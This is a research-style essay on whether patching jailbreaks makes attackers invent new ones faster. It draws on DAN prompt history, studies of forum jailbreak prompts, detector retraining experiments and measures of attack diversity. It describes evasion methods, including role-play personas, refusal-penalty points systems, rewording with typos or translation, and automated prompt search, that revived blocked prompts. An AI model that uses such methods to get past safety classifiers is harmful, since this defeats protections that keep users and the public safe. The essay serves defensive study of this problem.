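# Does patching jailbreaks make attackers diversify faster?

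## What jailbreaks, patches and attack diversity are

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. For example, companies train their chatbots to refuse to help make biological weapons, and a jailbreak wraps or disguises such a request so that the model answers anyway. Two simple examples from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are very long prompts that flood the model and text in odd capital letters. When a company learns of a jailbreak, it usually makes a change, called a patch, that stops the jailbreak from working. It is hard to tell whether patches also make attackers invent new jailbreaks sooner than they otherwise would, because attacks can seem more varied after a patch for several reasons, some of which involve no invention.

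Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites "Do Anything Now", a text from ChatGPT's first months that worked equally well when attached to questions about hacking, weapons or sex. Universal jailbreaks are the ones worth copying, because whoever finds one can share it with strangers, who only have to add their own question.

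### Who makes jailbreaks and how they spread

Many of the people who make jailbreaks are hobbyists. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over about a year. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one jailbreak, while 28 accounts kept reworking their prompts for over 100 days. JailbreakChat, a source for *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), let members vote on prompts and listed the most popular first, so a prompt that worked could spread from its inventor to many other people without any of them inventing a new one.

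Researchers also make jailbreaks, and usually report them to the developer. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack models by arrangement with the developers, sometimes before release. Criminals usually don't report theirs. In *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, Antipov (2026) reported in July that a hacker had turned a Claude jailbreak into a commercial service.

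These groups have little reason to react alike. A hobbyist who loses a favourite prompt can give up, but a seller with paying customers can't, and a government tester is paid to continue. Jailbreaks also differ in how public they are. The draft severity scale that Anthropic proposed in 2026 gives a jailbreak the top score for "discoverability" if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A company can patch a confidential jailbreak before any attacker has used it, in which case the patch doesn't push any users to other attacks.

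### What a company can patch

The model itself is the slowest thing to change, because developers teach it to refuse by training it on examples, and retraining a large model takes a lot of time and money. Piet and colleagues say that the safety training in deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

Companies can respond to a jailbreak more quickly by retraining a safeguard classifier, a smaller, separate AI system that blocks prompts or answers it judges harmful, than by retraining the main model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had a new classifier ready within the eighteen days between 12 and 30 June. Repairs can be faster still when the tester and the company are in regular contact. OpenAI's *Working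 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototype safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them after each round, with meetings about once a week. Some of the fixes were to the product around the model, which had let harmful material in or out unchecked. OpenAI took one business day to fix two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, though these combined ordinary software bugs with a hijacking attack and were not jailbreaks in the usual sense.

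How quickly a company can patch a jailbreak depends on the flaw as well as on the part it changes. Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch whatever the company does.

Companies can also ban accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026; the January edition reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans and won 42,000 of those appeals. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure the number of jailbreakers or show that jailbreaking grew eightfold. Unlike the other measures, a ban removes a person but leaves the technique just as effective for that person's next account or for anyone else who has a copy.

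How much a patch covers matters as much as how fast it arrives. A narrow patch stops one prompt, or prompts very close to it, so an attacker can get round it with a few minutes' rewording. The safeguard that Shen and colleagues detected in ChatGPT in November 2023 seems to have been narrow. It cut the success of most of the prompts in their collection, but when they changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the forbidden result) rose from 0.477 to 0.857. Changing 5% raised it to 0.778.

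A broad patch targets the idea that many prompts share. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers had built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that exploit. The Fable 5 classifier falls between narrow and broad. It blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, so it covers many different wordings, but it targets only that technique.

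Broader defences produce more false positives, which are harmless requests wrongly blocked. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it acknowledged that the new Fable 5 classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging. Customer complaints therefore give a company a reason to patch narrowly, or to loosen its defences later.

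### Variants, techniques and substitution

Suppose a patch blocks a popular jailbreak, and a month later an observer finds twenty new prompts in circulation. They may all be variants, which reword or re-encode the old jailbreak but keep its underlying idea, or some may use a new technique, meaning a new underlying idea. To use Anthropic's two examples, two very long prompts are variants of the same technique, while odd capitalization is a different technique. Polymorphic malware, an extreme case from antivirus history, alters its own code with every copy and so produces endless variants of one program.

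Attackers may also respond to a patch without writing any new prompts. They can substitute, which means moving to another attack, model or service that already existed, and they have many to choose from. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of UK AISI's attack team, Davies compared the latest models of several companies and found that some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Within a single model the gap could be wider, from ten minutes for harmful categories on which the company had spent less effort to roughly five hours for requests about biological misuse. For someone who wants malware and is blocked by one model, trying another company's model is easier than inventing a technique.

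Whether a prompt is a new technique or a variant of an old one is a matter of judgement, and two careful people sorting the same prompts will sometimes disagree. The choice matters because if a study counts every new wording as a new attack, almost any narrow patch will appear to cause a sudden rise in attack diversity.

### The effective number of attacks

A count of attacks doesn't reflect how much people use each one. Four equally popular jailbreaks are more diverse than one dominant jailbreak and three that few people use, but the count is four in both cases. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they have a standard solution. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* describes it for any collection that can be divided into types.

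Let p be each attack's share of all attempts. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

The Shannon entropy, H, measures how uncertain an observer would be about which attack comes next. The effective number of attacks, exp(H), is the number of equally common attacks that would be as diverse as the observed mix. Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* why the exponential is needed. Sixteen equally common species should be twice as diverse as eight, but the base-2 entropy only rises from 3 to 4. Raising 2 to the power of each entropy gives back 8 and 16.

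Suppose four attacks account for 80, 10, 5 and 5 of 100 jailbreak attempts. The four terms of the sum are about 0.179, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150, so H is about 0.71 and the effective number of attacks is about 2.0. This means the mix is about as diverse as two equally popular attacks.

A patch then removes the first attack completely, and the people who used it give up. Twenty attempts remain, split 50%, 25% and 25% among the other three attacks. H rises to about 1.04 and the effective number to about 2.8. By this measure diversity has risen by 40%, although nobody has invented a new attack and there are 80 fewer attempts.

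That is only one of the things the displaced users might do. The table works out two more.

| What the users of the first attack do | Attempts | Attacks in use | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on (no patch) | 100 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Give up | 20 | 3 | 2.8 |
| All switch to the second attack | 100 | 3 | 1.5 |
| All adopt a newly invented technique | 100 | 4 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the only case in which the patch led to an invention, the effective number stays the same because the new technique has taken over the old one's share. The effective number measures how evenly use is spread at a given moment. It is useful, but it can mislead in both directions as a test of whether attackers are inventing faster, so it should be reported with the number of attempts and a list of when each technique first appeared.

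Another problem is that counting variants of an attack separately raises the effective number. Jost points out that splitting every species into two equal halves and counting each half as a species exactly doubles the effective number, whatever the shares were. Likewise, if each of the four attacks circulates in two equally popular wordings and the wordings are counted separately, the effective number rises from 2.0 to 4.1 (both rounded).

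Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* offers a way to reduce this problem. Their formula uses a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of types, as well as the shares. Inside the logarithm, it replaces each type's share with the sum of all shares, weighted by their similarity to that type. If the two wordings of each attack are 0.9 similar and different attacks have nothing in common, the eight wordings have an effective number of about 2.1, close to the original figure. Somebody still has to choose the 0.9, but that choice is now explicit and open to dispute instead of hidden in the decision about what to count.

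### Four explanations for new attacks after a patch

Patching could make attackers diversify faster through selection. A patch blocks the attacks it covers, much as an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, and makes the attacks it misses more valuable. People who relied on a blocked attack then have a motive to search for others. If this happens, new techniques should cluster in the weeks after a patch and target the patched model in particular, and companies that patch more often should see more clusters. The experience of Davies's team is consistent with this. The team broke one model in ten minutes with an attack already in public circulation, but took over seven hours to break another released six months later. Davies adds that the team came up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. However, the team's members are professionals whose job is to keep going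 until something breaks, so they may not be representative of other attackers. More sophisticated attacks are also not necessarily more varied.

A patch can also give attackers information, because a user whose request is blocked learns something about what the system detects and can alter the prompt and try again. Most of Fable 5's blocks are visible to the user. Fortune (2026) reported that its cybersecurity and biology restrictions openly switch the user to a weaker model, whereas a restriction on help with AI development at first weakened the answers without notice. Anthropic made that restriction visible too after protests, as Willison (2026) noted. There are good reasons to tell honest customers when a filter has caught them, but the notice also informs attackers. Anthropic's government testers showed how useful feedback can be when they were given more of it, since they could see the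 classifier's scores and used them to refine their attacks. If attackers learn from blocks in this way, they should respond within hours or days, largely with variants close to the blocked prompts, and more slowly where the company blocks silently. The visibility of the block would then matter more than the frequency of patching.

The new attacks might have appeared even without patches. People keep getting new models to break, forum users upvote clever prompts, and some companies pay for jailbreaks. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for security flaws, reports that four teams earned $55,000 from Anthropic in one jailbreak challenge. Attacks with these causes should follow launches and contests, and should be just as common against models that nobody has patched. They can be very hard to distinguish from attacks caused by selection. According to CNAS, 1,700 hours of attacks on one of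 Anthropic's defences had produced no universal jailbreak by January 2026. In February, UK AISI published a stronger automated method of attack. The better defence may have prompted the better attack, but UK AISI also employs people to devise attacks all year round, so the timing fits both explanations. Launches are also hard to interpret because companies often release a new model and new safeguards on the same day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

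The remaining possibility is that patches discourage people. When Anthropic invited the public to test its classifiers in 2025, Sharma, an Anthropic employee, told Heaven (2025) in *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* that enough effort "deters a lot of people". Monitoring adds to this. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal attack on the full system set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account; the testers were exempt. If patches discourage people, we should expect fewer attempts and fewer new techniques after a patch, but not necessarily a lower effective number. In the worked example, the number rose because users of the most common attack gave up, so readers of a study that reported only this number could mistake successful deterrence for an arms race.

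All four could be true of different people at once. The 79% of accounts that shared one jailbreak might gradually leave after a patch, while a few dozen persistent users work harder. The total would then depend on which group the observer was watching.

### What evidence of acceleration would need

Patches make attackers diversify faster if attackers' techniques diversify at a higher rate after a patch than they would have without it. To support this claim, a study needs a patch with a known date, counts of techniques before and after that date, and an unpatched comparison group.

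Patch dates are scarce. Shen and colleagues had to infer ChatGPT's November 2023 safeguard from its effects. After the 6 November release, about 71% of their prompts worked less than one time in ten, and OpenAI had announced no change that would explain it. Not every dated update tightens safeguards, either. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August 2026 cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. A study that counted every entry in a company's list of updates as a patch would mix opposite treatments.

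Testing whether a patch makes attackers diversify faster requires counting new techniques by a rule fixed in advance, starting early enough to show the trend before the patch. If three new techniques a month appeared before the patch and three a month appear after it, the patch has not sped up diversification, even if forums are busier. The effort spent searching for techniques must also stay constant, because a well-publicised patch attracts journalists and researchers, who will find techniques that existed before it.

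Without a comparison, we can't tell the new attacks a patch provoked from those that would have appeared anyway. Jailbreaks change over time even when nobody is trying to evade a particular detector. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on one month's jailbreaks missed more and more of them as the year went on, in a study that assumed attackers did not know the detector existed. The natural comparison is a similar model that its owner did not patch over the same months. This comparison is imperfect because attackers can move between the two models. If they leave the patched model for the unpatched one, activity rises in the comparison group and hides some of the patch's effect. If techniques devised against the patched model spread to the other, attacks on the two models will look alike, even though the patch caused the changes in both.

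Studying the effect of update cadence, meaning how often and how regularly a company patches, requires even more evidence. One patch with one comparison can show that patching matters, but not whether ten small patches lead attackers to invent more than a single large one does. To test that, researchers would have to find or build two comparable systems whose owners fix the same flaws on different schedules.

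## ChatGPT jailbreak prompts after the updates of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about two weeks later users had a jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which asks the chatbot to play a character who ignores OpenAI's rules. Reddit users soon published DAN 2.0, 3.0 and 5.0. The dates give little support to the belief, held by some of these users, that OpenAI was blocking the old versions as fast as they could write new ones. If that belief were true, the version numbers would be a record of attackers responding to patches.

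### The numbered versions of DAN

Accounts differ on who wrote the first DAN prompt. The Know Your Meme entry *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the Reddit user Seabout with the first guide, posted on 15 December 2022. Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* credits another user, walkerspider. Business Insider interviewed walkerspider, an electrical engineering student who got the idea while scrolling through r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where many people were making "evil" versions of the chatbot.

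The table sets the versions against the changes to the model in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company's dated public list of updates.

| Version | Date | Why users made it | Latest model update on OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 15 December 2022 | Imitation of other "evil" characters | 15 December: fewer refusals |
| DAN 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | Problems with the first version | 15 December |
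| DAN 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | Unknown | 9 January: better factuality |
| DAN 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | The chatbot kept dropping the role | 30 January: better factuality and mathematics |
| DAN 6.0 and 7.0 | February 2023 | DAN 5.0 seemed weaker | 30 January, or 13 February: capacity and speed |

The first DAN appeared on the same day as an update that made ChatGPT less likely to refuse, so it wasn't a response to a stricter model. DAN 2.0 came one day later and fixed faults in the original. The person who wrote a version 2.5 had noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made the chatbot drop the character. Learning from refusals in this way would have worked just as well if the model had never changed.

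DAN 3.0 looks like the best match, because it has the same date as an update and Know Your Meme places an OpenAI crackdown around that time. However, OpenAI described the update only as a general improvement with better factuality. DAN 3.0 may even have come before the new model, which came online after an outage on the Tuesday (10 January), according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023).

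The clearest claim of a patch concerns DAN 5.0. Its author, SessionGloomy, had found that ChatGPT abandoned the role whenever a request was too obvious, so they added a points system that punished the character for refusing. Tangermann reports in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* that SessionGloomy later suspected OpenAI had weakened the prompt, but had not confirmed it. Other users then helped to produce DAN 6.0 and 7.0, and somebody posted SAM, or "simple DAN", which was only a few lines long. By 6 February, people on r/ChatGPT were asking whether OpenAI had trained the model to ignore the name DAN, and whether to rename the character.

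Users had no good way to tell whether a prompt had been patched. DAN 5.0 had never worked reliably. Gorrell counted roughly two Reddit comments saying that it failed for each one saying that it worked, and couldn't get it to break OpenAI's content rules. ChatGPT's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so users can easily mistake a chance failure for a patch.

No entry in OpenAI's list of updates from December 2022 to December 2023 mentions jailbreaks, but the company could have patched them without announcing it. It did disclose one fix of another kind in July 2023, when it switched off web browsing because users could get the full text of web pages through it. The list has at least one entry for ten of the twelve months of 2023, so nearly any new prompt will have followed an update of some sort.

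The DAN series is also poor evidence of diversification, because every version is a variant of one technique, role play. People who read each other's posts produced these variants quickly. Other techniques were already circulating. Gorrell describes an older prompt, "Ranti", which had the chatbot recite a lecture on OpenAI's rules before breaking them.

### How Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts

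Shen and colleagues went beyond anecdotes like these by collecting 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from users' labels. To check those labels, three people independently sorted a random sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

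The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by wording. For every pair of prompts, they calculated the Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other) and converted it to a similarity score. They linked each pair that scored above 0.5, then used an algorithm to find clusters with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call communities. Three other algorithms gave 127, 130 and 140, so the total doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm, but the threshold of 0.5 is a judgement.

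Communities group prompts by wording, so a community is not the same as a variant or a technique. The word "dan" is among the ten most characteristic words of four of the eleven largest communities, and "betterdan" is among those of a fifth, so someone sorting by idea might well merge several of them. An old idea in entirely new words, however, would count as a new community.

Over 90% of the communities contained fewer than nine prompts. These small communities involved an average of two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers named the eleven largest and described how each worked. "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close relatives. "Advanced" combines several techniques, including a pretend developer mode, and its prompts are about twice as long as those in "Basic". "Opposite" prompts have the model play two characters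 who contradict each other, and "Virtualization" prompts place the request inside a fictional world.

The start dates of these eleven communities are the study's closest record of when new kinds of attack appeared. Nine began between 8 January and 3 April 2023, when ChatGPT was new and its audience was growing fast. The other two began on 28 May and 16 August, and none began after the large update of November. This appears to be the opposite of acceleration, but the count is biased against late communities, because one that started in November had only a few weeks to collect nine prompts. The recorded start dates can also be later than the true ones. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January, more than three weeks after the Reddit post of 15 December.

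"Basic" stopped circulating after October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may be the reason. But its last prompt dates from 11 October, nearly four weeks before the November version of the model came out, and their tests show that the previous version had hardly reduced the success of such prompts. Six of the eleven communities had disappeared by 6 November. People may have found something better or lost interest.

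The growing length of jailbreak prompts does look like a response to updates. Average length rose over the year and peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI brought out major releases. Shen and colleagues link the peaks to the releases because the releases had stronger security. But those were mainly launches of new features, and the June version of the model blocked almost nothing that the March version had let through. Longer prompts were not clearly more successful either, since the correlation between length and success was 0.156, too weak to distinguish from chance. Greater length also doesn't necessarily mean that attackers were using new kinds of prompts.

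### Where the prompts came from

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied over 75%, especially FlowGPT, where users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service. Two of the eleven largest communities, including the newest, existed only on FlowGPT. Any study of the autumn updates would therefore have to separate their effect from that of a popular new website.

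Most prompts appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. A community that the researchers named "Anarchy" began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. According to the comments, this was because its makers had asked people not to repost the prompts in public, where OpenAI might detect them. Attackers who fear a patch can thus hide their prompts, which makes public attacks look less varied. When a hidden prompt surfaces just after a patch, it looks new although it may be months old.

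Most contributors were casual, but the 28 persistent accounts shared an average of nine prompts each. The busiest account belonged to a Discord user who refined and posted 36 jailbreaks on three servers between February and October 2023. This user also quickly carried prompts over from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, to the newer GPT-4 and to Google's Bard. New models gave this user new targets whether or not the old ones were patched.

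### Old prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

To test whether OpenAI's updates had stopped the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the eleven largest communities, 55 in all. They combined each prompt with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. They compared three dated versions of GPT-3.5, and also tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities. The table gives the attack success rates.

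| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | Largest communities: average | Largest communities: best prompt | Smaller communities: average | Smaller communities: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The effectiveness of jailbreak prompts changed little between March and June. Forum users who wrote new jailbreaks in those months were mostly not replacing ones that had stopped working. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. The test doesn't cover the weeks when users were numbering their DAN prompts, because the earliest ChatGPT version tested dates from March.

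In November the average success rate fell sharply, and 39 of the 55 prompts dropped below 0.1. Questions without a jailbreak, shown in the table's first column, succeeded as often as before. That rate was high because the categories include legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway. OpenAI had therefore made the model more likely to refuse the jailbreaks rather than the subjects of the questions. Attaching a famous jailbreak to a question now gave a worse chance of an answer than asking outright. The model also refused harmless questions, such as a request to add one and one, when the researchers attached the blocked prompts to them.

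Either a separate filter or training the model on prompts copied from the forums would produce this pattern. In both cases, the refusals depended more on the text around the question than on the question itself.

A safeguard that depends on text should be vulnerable to changes in the text. Altering words with random typing errors raised the best prompt's success rate to 0.857. Translating prompts into Chinese and back raised the best rate to 0.600, and having another version of GPT-3.5 rephrase them raised it to 0.714 with the better of two methods. Beating the original score took fewer than four tries on average for the strongest prompts and fewer than ten for prompts in general.

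The 0.857 is the best case. The average across all the prompts recovered only to 0.279 with errors in 10% of the words, and to 0.388 with errors in 5%. The latter was the highest average that any method achieved, but it is still slightly below the 0.416 for a question with no jailbreak. Trivial changes revived the best attacks, but most of the old prompts stayed close to useless.

A patch of this kind gives attackers much more reason to produce variants of existing prompts than to develop new techniques. Shen and colleagues' method would not classify misspelled copies as a new community, because a prompt with errors in a tenth of its words is still far more than half similar to the original. Attackers could also switch to other prompts, since three from the smaller communities, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked over 80% of the time with no changes.

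It is unknown whether forum users did any of this, because the researchers did the rewording themselves. Their Reddit data end on 30 November, 24 days after the update, and their Discord data end on 25 December, too soon to show whether new techniques arrived faster than before. They also had no comparable unpatched model.

### The fortnightly retests of early 2024

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *JailbreakRadar*, provides a partial comparison. The team, which shares several members with the first, collected 17 attack methods and 160 forbidden questions. Every two weeks, they retested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. They requested each model by its general name, so they tested whichever version OpenAI assigned to that name at the time.

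On 16 February 2024 OpenAI switched the general name GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version. Nearly every attack became less successful. The human-written prompts, the three with the most votes on JailbreakChat, lost most of their effect, as did most attacks that encode or translate a question to disguise it. GPT-4 stayed on its June 2023 version, and the researchers saw only small declines in two methods on it. Since both models were tested with the same attacks and questions, the new version is the most likely reason the attacks became less successful on GPT-3.5.

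Some methods held up much better on GPT-3.5. In two of them, PAIR and TAP, a second AI model reads the target's answers and rewrites the prompt until the prompt works. A third, GPTFuzz, makes random changes to existing jailbreaks. After a patch, the owner of such a program doesn't have to invent anything, because the program can continue searching from where it left off.

Chu and colleagues also tested filters placed in front of the models. A small safeguard classifier called Prompt-Guard cut the success rate of human-written prompts, and of nearly all the automated attacks that start from them, almost to zero. TAP, which needs no such starting text, still succeeded 59% of the time. A filter like this leaves attackers with the methods that have no recognisable template. But all the methods existed before the experiment and no attacker was reacting to the filter, so the experiment can show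 which attacks survive but not whether anybody invents more of them.

The February switch also makes the date of the earlier patch less certain. Developers who used the model's general name kept getting the June version for more than three months after OpenAI published the November one. For these developers, old jailbreaks would have kept working throughout the period that Shen and colleagues covered. It is unclear when the ChatGPT website changed over, because OpenAI listed only customised chatbots in its entry for 6 November. Some people in the data may have encountered the new safeguard immediately, and others not until 2024.

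### The forums after 2023

OpenAI has long since replaced the models in these tests, and the places where people swapped jailbreaks have also changed. *PrompTrend* (2025), a later study of jailbreaks across online platforms, found that 42.9% of them first appeared on Discord. That fits the earlier pattern, in which prompts tended to start on Discord or Reddit and reach the websites later.

Prompts from Discord worked only 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%, compared with an average of 68.5% in Shen and colleagues' test of the March 2023 model. The two studies used different questions, models and standards of success, so the difference doesn't measure how much safeguards improved. It does suggest that by 2025 a jailbreak copied from a public page had become unlikely to work. If so, the casual users who once relied on copying had more reason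 to give up or to learn to write their own, but the success rates don't show which they did.

JailbreakChat was the first of the main sites to fade. It added no new prompts after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, though Piet and colleagues, who later built part of a dataset from its prompts, say that its owner maintained it into 2024. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew despite two years of updates to ChatGPT. It had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected its posts, and over 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, as PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. This growth is only weak evidence of how many people were inventing jailbreaks, since anyone could join just to read, and ChatGPT had far more users by then.

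Reddit cited its Rule 8, which forbids interfering with normal use of the site, in its notice. Members had no warning. Many moved to Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single owner could remove them. At about the same time, the social network X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, spotted the change.

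Closing a forum or banning an account leaves every jailbreak technique as effective as before. Closing a forum also makes jailbreaking harder to measure. Someone who counted only Reddit posts would see a sudden collapse in jailbreaking after the ban, even though many of the members had moved to Discord, where the makers of "Anarchy" had already kept their prompts out of public view for months. A researcher repeating Shen and colleagues' count on the models of 2026 would lack two of its original sources, JailbreakChat and the largest Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks.

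## How jailbreak attempts changed over months of use

Public posts show which jailbreaks people shared, but not how many people used each one or for how long. Two studies from 2025 tried to follow use over time. They measured different things, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Piet and colleagues found that jailbreaks changed enough during 2023 to make a detector steadily worse. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found that users' attempts hardly changed, and they reject the idea of an escalating arms race between attackers and defenders. Neither team counted the techniques in use.

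### Ten months of partly simulated attacks

Piet and colleagues built a dataset to measure how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. The best test data would have been the private traffic of a company such as OpenAI, but that wasn't available. Their substitute covers late February to late December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, which are real messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models. About 900 of the jailbreaks are prompts with recorded dates from Shen and colleagues' collection, which the team checked and relabelled.

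The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of JailbreakChat's data over the ten months, including the votes for each prompt. The team kept 76 universal jailbreaks from these copies and estimated each one's votes for the days between copies. They drew ten prompts for each day. About half the draws imitated novices, who use whatever is popular, so a prompt with 200 net votes was twice as likely to be drawn as one with 100. The rest imitated experienced users, who follow trends, so a prompt's chances depended on how fast its votes were rising. The team gave each jailbreak its own harmful question so that a detector couldn't do well by memorising common questions.

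The detector was a small language model trained on the first month of data. The team set it to block 0.1% of harmless requests. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

This is good evidence of distribution shift, but much of the shift may have come from changes in popularity. The 3,000 simulated attacks are copies of 76 prompts. If Shen and colleagues are right that JailbreakChat added no prompts after May 2023, any later change in these attacks came from votes moving between existing prompts, which is substitution. The team also dated each prompt to the day it gained the most votes and ignored its earlier history, so a prompt posted in spring could appear in the data as new in summer.

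Piet and colleagues suggest that the shift happened because companies trained their models to resist known jailbreaks, so successful ones had to evolve. Their data can't test this, because they didn't compare the attacks with a record of patches and had no unpatched model for comparison. Shen and colleagues' tests are evidence against this explanation for much of the period, because the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted the old prompts hardly any better than the March version.

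The miss rates may be too low. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt websites, while the harmless messages came from a chat service. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *BrowseSafe++* that a detector trained on separately collected attacks and harmless examples may learn to tell the two sources apart instead of learning to recognise attacks. If that happened here, the detector would do worse on real traffic, where both kinds of message come from the same place.

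### How often the detector needed retraining

The team next tried retraining the detector every week, using either correct human labels or labels the detector itself had assigned to that week's messages. Over the whole test, the detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks without retraining and 0.3% with either kind of retraining, with the false positive rate still at 0.1%. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the previous week's detector could still recognise almost all of the new attacks and label them correctly.

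Retraining once a month worked as well as retraining weekly if the detector had started with a full month of human labels. In the last month of data, both versions missed 0.3% of jailbreaks.

The interval mattered more when the detector started with only one week of human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed in that case. It uses a false positive rate of 0.3% because the self-trained detector could no longer reach 0.1%.

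| Labels used for retraining | Every week | Every month | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| The detector's own labels | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

A detector trained on the same first week and never retrained also missed 4.5% of jailbreaks, so retraining on its own labels every two months did not help. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-training made detection worse. The detector that was never retrained missed 2.0%, the one retrained weekly missed 2.5%, and the one retrained every two months missed 3.7%. A detector that is poor at recognizing jailbreaks at the start will mislabel some messages and then train on those wrong labels. The team ran each comparison only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

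They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the messages the detector was least sure about. When the detector started with a month of human labels, this raised the share of missed jailbreaks from 0.2% to 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, which was slightly worse than not retraining.

A company might not notice such a decline. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a drop in a classifier's accuracy produces no error signal until someone labels new examples, which can take days or weeks.

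These results show how update frequency affects the defender. They can't show whether frequent patches change attackers' behavior, because the team replayed the same attacks under every update schedule, assuming that attackers ignored the detector.

Most jailbreaks of 2023 probably resembled earlier ones. If many unfamiliar techniques had appeared every few weeks, monthly retraining should have done worse than weekly retraining. The team also tested the self-trained detector on two unfamiliar automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, whose output looks quite unlike a forum prompt. Among attacks that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught only 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. The jailbreaks of 2023 caused no comparable drop in detection.

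The last month of data began about three weeks after the November update that made most of the old prompts nearly useless on GPT-3.5. The detector retrained monthly still caught 99.7% of that month's jailbreaks, which suggests that users had not rushed to unfamiliar techniques. This is weak evidence, though, because most of the data came from votes on JailbreakChat, which had stopped adding prompts. A new technique couldn't have appeared in those votes, however popular it was elsewhere.

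### The complexity of two million conversations

Creo and colleagues combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 real conversations. Nearly 90% of these came from WildChat and a similar collection called LMSYS. The smaller datasets included conversations from two public contests at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where people had tried to make chatbots misbehave.

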